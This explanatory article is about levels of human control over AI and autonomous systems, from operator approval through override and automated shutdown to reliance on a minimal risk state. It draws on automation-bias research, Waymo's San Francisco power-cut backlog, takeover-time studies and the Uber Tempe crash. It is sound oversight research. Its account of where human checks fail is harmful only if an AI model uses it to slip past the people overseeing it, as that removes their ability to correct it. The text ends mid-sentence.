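# Levels of human control over AI systems, from operational control to reliance on a minimal risk state

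## What are the four levels of human control?

Human control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is people's ability to keep the system from doing harm by deciding what it does, stopping it, or refusing to put it into use. The subject belongs partly to AI governance and partly to safety engineering, and safety engineers have long dealt with similar problems in railways, aircraft and factory machinery. Human control matters most for autonomous systems, which *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that can take decisions free from direct human control.

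John McDermid, a professor of software engineering who then directed a research programme on the safety of robots and autonomous systems, described four levels of human control in a short University of York blog post, *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019). At the first level, a person approves each action the system proposes. At the second, the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when it goes wrong. At the third, a mechanism may switch the system off automatically because nobody could step in fast enough. At the fourth, switching the system off would itself be dangerous, so people may have to trust it to keep operating until it reaches a state of minimal risk, such as a car parked at the side of the road. McDermid argued that people remain in control at every level, though less and less directly. He also argued that the more they rely on the technology, the more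 they must establish about it before using it.

McDermid complained that people who write principles for AI often ask for "human control" without explaining what it means, how a designer could build it, or how anyone could check that it works. He named no one, but *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group for the European Commission and published five months earlier, is an example of such principles. It calls for proper oversight and offers three approaches: "human-in-the-loop" (roughly, a person takes part in each decision), "human-on-the-loop" (a person watches over the running system) and "human-in-command" (a person has authority over whether and how to use it at all). The group also produced a checklist that developers fill in for themselves. A developer would need more detail to decide which approach suits a stock exchange or a ship, and what evidence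 would support that choice.

Later law is more exact. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to decide not to use it, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". That condition matters because only some systems are safe as soon as they stop. McDermid based much of his scheme on this difference.

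### Acting during operation and deciding beforehand

McDermid describes two routes to control in the University of York post. People can act while the system runs, by intervening in its decisions or overriding them. This works only where they have time to understand what the system recommends or is about to do, knowledge of its limits and surroundings, and enough practice to intervene properly. McDermid also mentions evidence that people may lose concentration and may be unwilling to overrule technology they have learnt to trust.

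Before the system runs, people can also assess whether it is safe, ethical, legal and well enough understood, and then permit or refuse its use. Where operators cannot intervene, people have only this earlier decision to rely on. McDermid's claim that human control is always possible depends on counting this decision as a form of human control, which is disputable. He then asks whether people can turn the system off without bad consequences, or whether it must keep working for a while to be safe.

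### From the judge to the ship

McDermid's example of operational control is a judge who receives a sentencing recommendation from a computer system. The recommendation has no effect until the judge passes sentence. The judge also has sources of knowledge independent of the system, such as case law. McDermid stresses this independence because a person who knows only what the system supplies about a case may end up clicking "OK" on each proposal automatically, which makes the control an illusion. He concludes that a system overseen in this way needs about as much assurance (justified confidence that it will work as claimed) as one that relies on an automated off switch, so requiring human approval does not reduce what the developer has to prove.

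With an override, the system acts and a person may stop it, correct it or take over. McDermid discusses operational control and override under a single heading. His closing sequence also combines them, as operational control "through intervention or override", followed by the off switch and then the minimal risk state. Read strictly, the sequence has three steps, and the first covers two rather different arrangements.

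Operational control and an override are worth distinguishing because they differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Operational control, in this narrower sense, means that the system's proposal takes effect only after a person has decided on it. An override is a person's intervention in a system that is already acting on its own. If a judge falls asleep, nobody is sentenced, but if the driver of a highly automated car falls asleep, the car keeps going, whether or not it is driving correctly. Inattention under operational control therefore causes delay, which can also do harm if the decision is urgent, while inattention under an override lets the system's mistakes go uncorrected. McDermid also uses driving to illustrate how skills fade, since someone who rarely has to take the wheel may do it badly when needed.

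McDermid's example of an automated off switch comes from share trading. Computerised stock markets automatically suspend trading in a share when its value leaves a defined range, which he describes as an automated version of the human intervention. People's role is to satisfy themselves beforehand that the switch will reliably detect undesirable behaviour and act fast enough to prevent harm, and that the shutdown itself is safe and secure. Engineers and regulators know this sort of device well, although McDermid adds that machine learning complicates it when the system keeps adapting in operation. An automated off switch is suitable only if stopping is acceptable, as it is in share trading, where a suspension inconveniences anyone who wanted to sell but the market can reopen.

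A car in moving traffic cannot just switch off. It has to keep steering and braking until it reaches what McDermid calls a "minimum risk state", such as a standstill at the side of the road, which he estimates might take a few tens of seconds. A ship may have to keep up normal operations for several days to reach port, although McDermid also allows for it to stay where it is until a rescue mission brings it in. The fault that made the ship abandon its voyage may still be there, and others may follow. So before the ship sails, people need grounds for believing that it will cope with failures on the way, including failures of its AI components. This is why McDermid considers the minimal risk state the most challenging of the levels to assure.

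| Level | Example | Who or what acts | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Judge with a sentencing recommendation | A person decides, and only then does anything happen | The person's time, independent knowledge and skills |
| Override | Driver taking over a highly automated car | The system acts; a person may step in | The person's readiness to step in, and the means of doing so |
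| Automated off switch | Suspension of share trading | The system acts; a mechanism stops it | Detection, speed, and the safety of stopping |
| Minimal risk state | Car pulling over; ship making for port | The system acts and brings itself to safety | The system's ability to keep working safely despite faults |

### Which level does a system need?

McDermid did not write his scheme as a decision procedure, but it converts into one easily enough.

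1. Do people have the time, knowledge and skills to intervene? If they do, they can use operational control or an override, depending on whether the system can wait for an answer.
2. If they do not, is stopping the system harmless? If it is, an automated off switch may be enough.
3. If stopping does harm, can the system keep working safely until it reaches a minimal risk state?
4. If it cannot, nobody should deploy it.

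If none of the levels can give people sufficient confidence in a system, their remaining option is to prevent it from operating. McDermid does not say this explicitly, but it can be inferred from his views that people need such confidence before a system operates and that they exercise control by allowing or preventing its operation. For example, a cargo ship with no crew and no remote operator should stay in harbour if its builders cannot show that it would steer safely for days after a fault and it cannot safely hold its position until rescuers arrive.

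The answers depend on where a system works as well as on its design. The same ship might pass easily on a short harbour crossing with a tug a few minutes away. One system may also need several of the levels at once. For example, a car can let its driver take over at any time and still pull over by itself if the driver fails to respond.

More human control does not necessarily make a system safer, so the sequence is not a scale from safe to dangerous. In a later paper, *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) doubt that labelling "levels" of autonomy helps much. One such scale, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, grades how much of the driving a car does for itself. They would rather look at the risk directly and analyse which functions fall to the human and which to the system. For example, around levels 2 and 3 of the driving scale, control is shared, and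 a driver has to supervise the car or take over when it asks. They think this may be riskier than levels 4 and 5, where the car does not count on a driver to rescue it, because people find supervision and handover difficult. They are discussing levels of autonomy rather than levels of control, but the same reasoning applies to an override, which gives people more direct control than a minimal risk state does but may be less safe.

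### Assurance, safety cases, operating domains and guards

McDermid defines assurance as "justified confidence", with the emphasis on "justified". A developer who has watched a few successful demonstrations may feel very confident and have almost no assurance. In the University of York post, he asks for assurance of the human controls as well as the system, so a stop button also needs evidence that it works.

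Engineers commonly justify their confidence in a system with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Hawkins and colleagues supply a template for autonomous systems. It starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and divides this into two claims, that the system is safe within the conditions its developers defined and that it remains safe outside them. Narrower claims support each of these, down to individual safety requirements and the test results or other evidence that the system meets them. Someone, often a regulator, then decides whether to accept the case. McDermid would like to see this practice in fields that do not yet have it, and he mentions recommender systems, which pick out videos or products for people. He adds that regulators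 will need the knowledge and skills to judge the cases they receive.

The York engineers do not claim to have settled how much evidence is enough. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" exists, and McDermid and colleagues concede that their approach is not precise about the level of evidence a safety case needs. The claim that people must prove more as control becomes less direct is therefore not quantified.

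A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its developers have designed it to work safely and shown that it does. A description of this domain can have too little detail or too much. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot in an office. A description that lists only "walls" and "doors" leaves out their material, which matters because some sensors, such as lidar (which measures distance with laser light), may fail to detect a translucent door. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians, "people" is too coarse, since children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. But with too much detail, the combinations multiply until nobody can analyse them.

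A narrow domain makes this much easier. London's Docklands Light Railway has run autonomously for years with a good safety record, and McDermid and colleagues point to its controlled surroundings, where physical barriers restrict access to the tracks and a signalling system controls train movements. Roads have no comparable controls. McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay inside its domain, and handing control back to a human when it leaves may be impracticable or even unethical. Developers who follow the guidance from Hawkins and colleagues must therefore show that the system recognises the boundary of its domain, and define a strategy for minimising risk beyond it.

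A guard is a separate component that checks a system's behaviour while it runs and steps in when the system crosses a limit. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how the critical components behave, which they regard as infeasible for AI and machine learning. They therefore propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with layers of less complex systems, some of which engineers can build by conventional methods and assure to a high standard. The limit on share prices is about as simple as a guard can be, since comparing a price with a range takes no AI, however elaborate the trading programs are. A guard for the ship would have a much harder job, because it would have to judge for days whether the ship was sailing safely and could not respond to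 every doubt by switching the ship off.

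## What does a person need in order to have operational control?

In his University of York post, McDermid says operational control depends on whether the person deciding has the time, knowledge and skills to do so. He offers these conditions as design criteria, so a developer can ask whether the users of a particular system in a particular workplace meet them. He raises willingness to disagree with the machine separately, when discussing assurance, because someone may have the time, knowledge and skills to reject a recommendation and still accept it.

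The person needs enough time to understand the recommendation and compare it with the alternatives, including doing nothing. How long this takes depends on the case, but the time available may depend on how many other cases are waiting.

Knowledge is the most demanding condition. The person has to know the system's limitations, the consequences of the action, and any ethical problems it raises, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy. The person must also know the surroundings, since an action that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another.

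McDermid uses "skills" to mean the ability to carry out the intervention well. Old skills can fade, and a new system may call for skills that nobody has needed before. For example, a radiologist who has read mammograms for twenty years may never have had to judge when to doubt a computer's reading of one. McDermid thinks introducing AI may require specific training for this reason.

The person also needs authority, which McDermid seems to take for granted. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) discusses "meaningful human control", an idea that grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, and insists that human choices must shape the outcome. If a doctor disputes a diagnostic program's conclusion, the doctor must be able to change it, and the changed result must take effect.

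### Why the knowledge must come from outside the system

Suppose a program advises a bank to refuse a loan because the applicant earns too little, and the loan officer sees only the program's screen. If the program has the wrong income figure, the mistake affects both the recommendation and the reason for it. The officer can confirm that the reason supports the recommendation, but needs information from another source, such as a payslip, to discover the mistake. Without that information, the officer can do little except accept the recommendation.

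McDermid concludes that the more a person's knowledge depends on the system, the more the developer has to prove about the system. He therefore compares a person who has no independent source of information to an automated off switch. The comparison is reasonable, because nobody exercises independent judgement at the moment of decision in either case.

Showing the officer an explanation may not help, since that comes from the program too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI too much, but reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. An officer with a payslip can easily check a stated income, but could hardly check a claim that the applicant resembles people who defaulted.

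An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows how a remote human check can fail. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The assistant was more than a thousand miles away and presumably had only the information the car transmitted.

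The cause of the assistant's mistake is unclear. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks in *Remote Back Seat Operators* whether a slow connection had delivered out-of-date information and whether the assistant held a US driving licence. Waymo and six other companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case the car followed it.

### Will people disagree with the machine?

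Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated advice, and researchers first described it in aviation. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review covered aviation, medicine and military work. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts that they explained over-reliance by how people divide their attention. This suggests that telling reviewers to be careful may not be enough.

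The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the experimenters had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

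| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had relevant training and could see the mammogram for themselves, so they had an independent source of knowledge. Even so, the most experienced of them were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. However, the figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the drop comes from losing the help of correct advice rather than from being misled. A product that is wrong in 30% of cases would also be unusually bad, and radiologists who used it for months might learn to distrust it.

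The effect may not be limited to advice from machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the experimenters labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI.

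Whether people correct an AI system also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it requires filling in a form, designers should therefore expect fewer rejections, whatever the quality of the recommendations.

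*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a comparison of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Only 3.9% of the cadets followed incorrect advice, against 9.0% of the public. But both groups failed to follow correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Willingness to disagree is useful only if the person disagrees with the incorrect recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would block the system's correct advice along with its errors.

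*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of AMIE, a language model. General cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They usually caught these fabrications, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. In one respect, this trial is a better test of operational control than the mammogram study, because the model itself made the errors.

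Whether an experiment finds automation bias also seems to depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Courts use pretrial risk scores to make similar predictions when deciding whom to release before trial, but online workers paid by the task are poor stand-ins for judges. The four studies that found no bias all used experts on tasks that suited their work. Where such experts did show bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

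Experts doing their own jobs probably resist bad advice better than the most alarming results suggest, though the radiologists' results show that this can't be assumed. *Trusting the Tool* lists having people decide before they see the recommendation among the measures that reduce over-reliance. A judge could write down a provisional sentence, then read the computer's recommendation and explain any difference. But this takes longer than reading the recommendation first, so it adds to the time that operational control already requires.

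### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. A crossing that depends on this confirmation is under operational control, although the rest of the journey is not. Even then, the assistant's authority is incomplete. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that assistants answer the cars' requests without watching them continuously, and that the driving software can reject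 their advice.

Waymo (2026) says in its filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above usual and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

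By Waymo's count, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of these stops resulted from ordinary congestion or other people's driving rather than from dark signals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, and one car could make several. By comparison, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

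Even a small share of failures can do harm if they happen in the wrong places. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of one such case, in which a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The cars were also waiting for human help. The agency acknowledges that it cannot cleanly separate the problems caused by the cars from those caused by the power cut.

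Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and that a citywide power cut produced too many at once. It has since set up alerts for a sudden rise in requests, so that its staff can react sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests and the queue is shorter. This second change may well be sensible, but it leaves people fewer crossings to decide and so replaces some operational control with reliance on the car. By McDermid's reasoning, Waymo then has more to prove about how the car handles dark signals.

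Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, suspected that the problem went beyond a shortage of staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo had given its explanation, he offered several possible causes and labelled them as speculation. One was that Waymo might have a poor system for sorting, queuing and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle, a weakness he had seen elsewhere in the industry. He argued that this could make delays grow well beyond what a lack of capacity alone would cause. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Somebody may have to free one particular car first to clear such a jam, which is hard if the company's system treats every car as independent.

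Waymo confirmed the backlog but did not reveal how it ordered the requests. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that, at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said they had created a kind of triage for operational problems. That statement lends some support to Smith's suspicion. The representatives would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity.

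Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Waymo would then have exercised control by deciding whether to operate at all, which does not depend on answering each car. Waymo's changes have not stopped its cars from getting stranded. On 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic after a firework display and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The report gives no sign of a backlog of confirmation requests.

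### What happens when requests arrive too fast

Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars ask for help, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that the staff can answer 50 requests a minute and that 100 arrive. The backlog grows by 50 every minute, and after ten minutes 500 requests are waiting. A new request then waits 500 ÷ 50 = 10 minutes if the staff answer in order of arrival. More generally, if *a* requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer *s*, then after *t* minutes a new request waits

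*t* × (*a* ÷ *s* − 1) minutes.

If requests arrive twice as fast as the staff can handle them, the wait for a new request equals the time since the overload began. A car whose request arrives two minutes in would stand still for two minutes, long enough to count as one of the stops in Waymo's filing.

The delay also outlasts the overload. If arrivals drop to 40 a minute after ten minutes, the staff can reduce the backlog by only ten a minute and need another 50 minutes to clear it. But a waiting car may hold up others, which then send their own requests, so arrivals may not drop at all. This is one way the spiral that Smith describes can happen.

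The order in which cars get answers can matter more than the average wait. A car at the back of the queue waits ten minutes even if it is blocking an ambulance. Moving it to the front would delay each of the other cars by about 1.2 seconds, but a person or some part of the system first has to identify it as urgent.

The staff could also work faster. If 25 people each spend 30 seconds on a request, they give the 50 answers a minute. If they spend 15 seconds instead, they can give 100, and the queue stops growing. Waits would be short, but each person would have half as long to understand a request and might start clicking "OK" just to clear the queue. Short waits are poor evidence of control unless the company also measures how good the answers are.

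In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. This can work on an ordinary day, when the cars need help at different times. During a power cut, many cars need help at once, and average daily demand is a poor guide to how many assistants that would require. People who approve the actions of AI agents can also receive many requests at once.

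### What evidence would show that a person has control?

The most direct evidence is a trial with planted errors. The developer slips some wrong recommendations into normal work, without telling reviewers which they are, and arranges a second check to prevent harm. Each reviewer records a judgement before seeing the recommendation and a decision afterwards. The developer can then count how often wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement, a measure that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) traces to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. This measure starts from what reviewers thought without help, so it avoids the mammogram study's difficulty in separating the effect of misleading advice from the effect of losing useful advice.

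Such a trial should also include problems that the system fails to flag, to test whether reviewers miss them, and correct recommendations that look odd, to test whether reviewers reject them. The participants should be the people who will do the job, working at their usual pace, because results differ greatly between experts and online workers. Writing down a first judgement may itself make reviewers more careful, so if they will not do this in normal work, the developer needs to run some trials without it.

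To show whether people have enough time, a company would need to record how many requests arrive at the busiest moments, how long the slowest answers take, and how long people spend on each decision. Outsiders rarely get such figures, and all seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to say how often their remote staff step in. Safety researchers have often neglected workload. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, argue that assurance should cover workload, staffing levels and competence. They reviewed 22 projects from the programme McDermid had directed and found only one that had used a method for understanding the wider system in which people would work.

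Records from ordinary days would still not cover the worst case. Smart Cities Dive reported that law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author have proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. San Francisco has asked for similar exercises, on paper and, where needed, on the road. A useful exercise would send the remote staff as many requests as a citywide power cut might produce and check how quickly and how well they respond.

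A developer can test whether a reviewer's knowledge is independent by corrupting the system's data and leaving the other sources intact. In a mock case, the sentencing system might receive a criminal record that includes someone else's conviction, while the court's own file is correct. A judge who reads the court's file has a chance to notice the error. If that file is a printout from the same system, the judge can't discover the error from it, however much time or skill they have.

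## When does an override work?

A judge who needs longer to think can postpone a sentence, but a driver watching an automated car cannot postpone the traffic. An override has a deadline because the system is already acting. Before the deadline passes, the person has to:

1. notice that something is wrong;
2. understand what is happening;
3. decide what to do;
4. act, for example by pressing the brake.

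The system must then respond, and a car takes time to slow down. An override works only if

*notice* + *understand* + *decide* + *act* + *system responds* < *time to harm*,

counting from the moment when the person could first have noticed the problem.

### A worked example

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 70 mph, or 31.3 metres per second, towards a broken-down lorry that its sensors have missed. The driver could first see the lorry from 200 metres away, 6.4 seconds before the car would hit it. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 70 metres to stop. The driver therefore has 130 metres, or about 4.2 seconds, in which to start braking.

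The car takes 4.5 seconds to brake to a stop over the last 70 metres. At full speed it would cover that distance in 2.2 seconds, so braking has to begin 2.2 seconds before the expected collision and uses only that much of the 6.4 seconds. The table compares two drivers, with invented times for the human steps.

| Step | Driver watching the road | Driver reading a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1.0 s | 2.5 s |
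| Understand | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Decide | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Act | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Car responds | 2.2 s | 2.2 s |
| Total (6.4 s available) | 5.2 s | 7.2 s |

The first driver stops with about 36 metres to spare. The second is only 0.8 seconds late, but hits the lorry at about 43 mph.

### How long do drivers take to take over?

In their safety guidance, Hawkins and colleagues warn that a driver may need around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

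The figure originally comes from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), which reported results for 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. The automation controlled both speed and steering. It switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. On both drives, the car's wandering within its lane took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after a switch-off, although after about the first ten seconds the drivers steered more steadily if the switch-off had come at a regular time. They were steering throughout, so the result does not show that they needed that long to be able to avoid an obstacle.

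Most studies stop timing much earlier. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times. It measured the time from the takeover request or the dangerous event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. A more recent review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), gives the mean as 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

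Much of this range reflects how urgent the situation seemed. People who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while people who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers also responded faster if the request came as a sound or vibration, or if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly if they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

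Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that some individuals could have taken much longer than the average, and that the meta-analysis measured how soon drivers took over but not how well they drove afterwards. According to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. The automated lane-keeping system described in *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* requires the driver to take over within ten seconds of a request. The slowest of the 26 would have missed that deadline, though they might have taken over sooner if they had known about it.

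Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers do better when they have more time than they need, but worse when the warning comes far too early, partly because they may treat it as a false alarm. They propose predicting how long a given driver will need in a given situation and adding a buffer. This approach is promising but needs more research, and the car would have to recognise the problem early enough to give the warning.

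Many of these experiments also make the first step easy, because a signal prompts the driver to take over. If the automation does not detect its own mistake, it can't give a signal, and the driver has to notice the mistake unaided.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why the person may be badly prepared for this. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, dealt mainly with industrial plants, where operators in a control room monitored largely automatic processes. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks the designers could not automate, including rescuing the plant when the automation fails. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand lose the skill. They also lose track of the plant's current state and need time to work it out in an emergency. Bainbridge cited vigilance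 research that found even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and it gets worse as automation improves. In its investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the NTSB cites evidence that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when failures are rare.

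Improving the automation can still reduce risk, even if the supervisor becomes less attentive as a result. Suppose a system fails once in 100 hours and its supervisor misses 5% of the failures. Engineers improve it so that it fails once in 1,000 hours, but the supervisor grows less attentive and misses 30%. Over 10,000 hours, the number of missed failures falls from five to three. A developer who assumed that the supervisor would still miss only 5% would have expected 0.5 missed failures, underestimating the risk by a factor of six.

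Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or else giving them simulator practice, though she acknowledged that nobody can simulate unknown faults. The regular switch-offs in the motorway experiment resemble her first suggestion. They produced steadier steering, but Merat and colleagues did not consider them a practical way of keeping drivers involved.

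### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her from then on.

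| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
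| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow gradually |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object and could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although operators routinely encountered them on test drives.

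Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second, in case the danger was a false alarm, and relied on the operator to take over if it was real. The car did not alert her when the delay began. By the method of the worked example, braking from 43 mph uses up about 1.1 seconds, so with 1.2 seconds left she had about a tenth of a second to start braking. Her override could have worked only if she had already seen the danger.

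She had not, because she was looking down. She had put her phone, which was streaming a television show, at the bottom of the centre console, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards that spot. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards.

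The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and investigators calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The operator probably had nearly a second more than that. The investigators seem to have subtracted the whole 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop, but a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed.

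About 19 minutes before the collision, the car sounded an alert because the automation was disengaging, and the same operator took control three seconds later. This suggests that she could take over when something got her attention. In the collision, the override failed at the first step, which is noticing the need to act.

Uber had made that step less likely to succeed. About five months before the crash, it began testing with one operator in each car instead of two. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, to avoid interference between the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked ideally. The standard braking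 system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

### When the person is wrong

An override can also turn a safe situation into a dangerous one. Hawkins and colleagues describe operators who do not understand what a system is doing, wrongly decide it is malfunctioning, and take over. For example, an automated car might slow down for a cyclist the driver hasn't seen, and the driver might press the accelerator. Even a justified override can end in a collision. In an earlier incident in the NTSB report, an Uber operator took over to avoid an oncoming car but hit a parked one.

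Mistaken overrides matter more as the system improves. Suppose a system makes an error in one in 10,000 situations. Its supervisor catches 90% of the errors, but also steps in by mistake in one in 1,000 situations the system is handling well. In 100,000 situations, the supervisor makes nine necessary overrides and about 100 unnecessary ones. Most of the unnecessary ones may be harmless, such as braking on an empty road. But if each necessary override prevents one accident and one in ten unnecessary overrides causes one, the supervisor prevents nine accidents and causes about ten.

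Confusion about who is in charge is another danger. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a ship that steers itself where the channel is wide and hands control to the crew where it narrows. In a channel of varying width, control may pass back and forth repeatedly. The software might keep steering where the channel is too narrow for it, or it might hand over when the crew are not ready. It would help to display clearly who is steering and to have the software keep control until a crew member confirms the handover, provided it can still steer safely.

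Confusion over whether to follow a person or an automatic system contributed to a collision between two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, which killed all 71 people on board. One crew received an automatic instruction to climb, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller. The other crew also descended, following the automatic instruction in their own aircraft. Each crew followed an instruction that would have been reasonable by itself. International rules now tell pilots to follow the warning system if it conflicts with a controller. Some systems go further and take control from people, which creates other problems.

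### What should a stop control do?

Uber's test cars had a red knob that an operator could push down to disengage the automation. Braking, steering, accelerating or unfastening the seat belt also disengaged it. These controls handed the driving to the operator instead of making the software stop the car, so they were useful only if the operator was ready to drive. A designer therefore has to decide whether a control should stop the system or transfer it to a person, and make sure users know which it does.

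For industrial machines, the international standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways of stopping:

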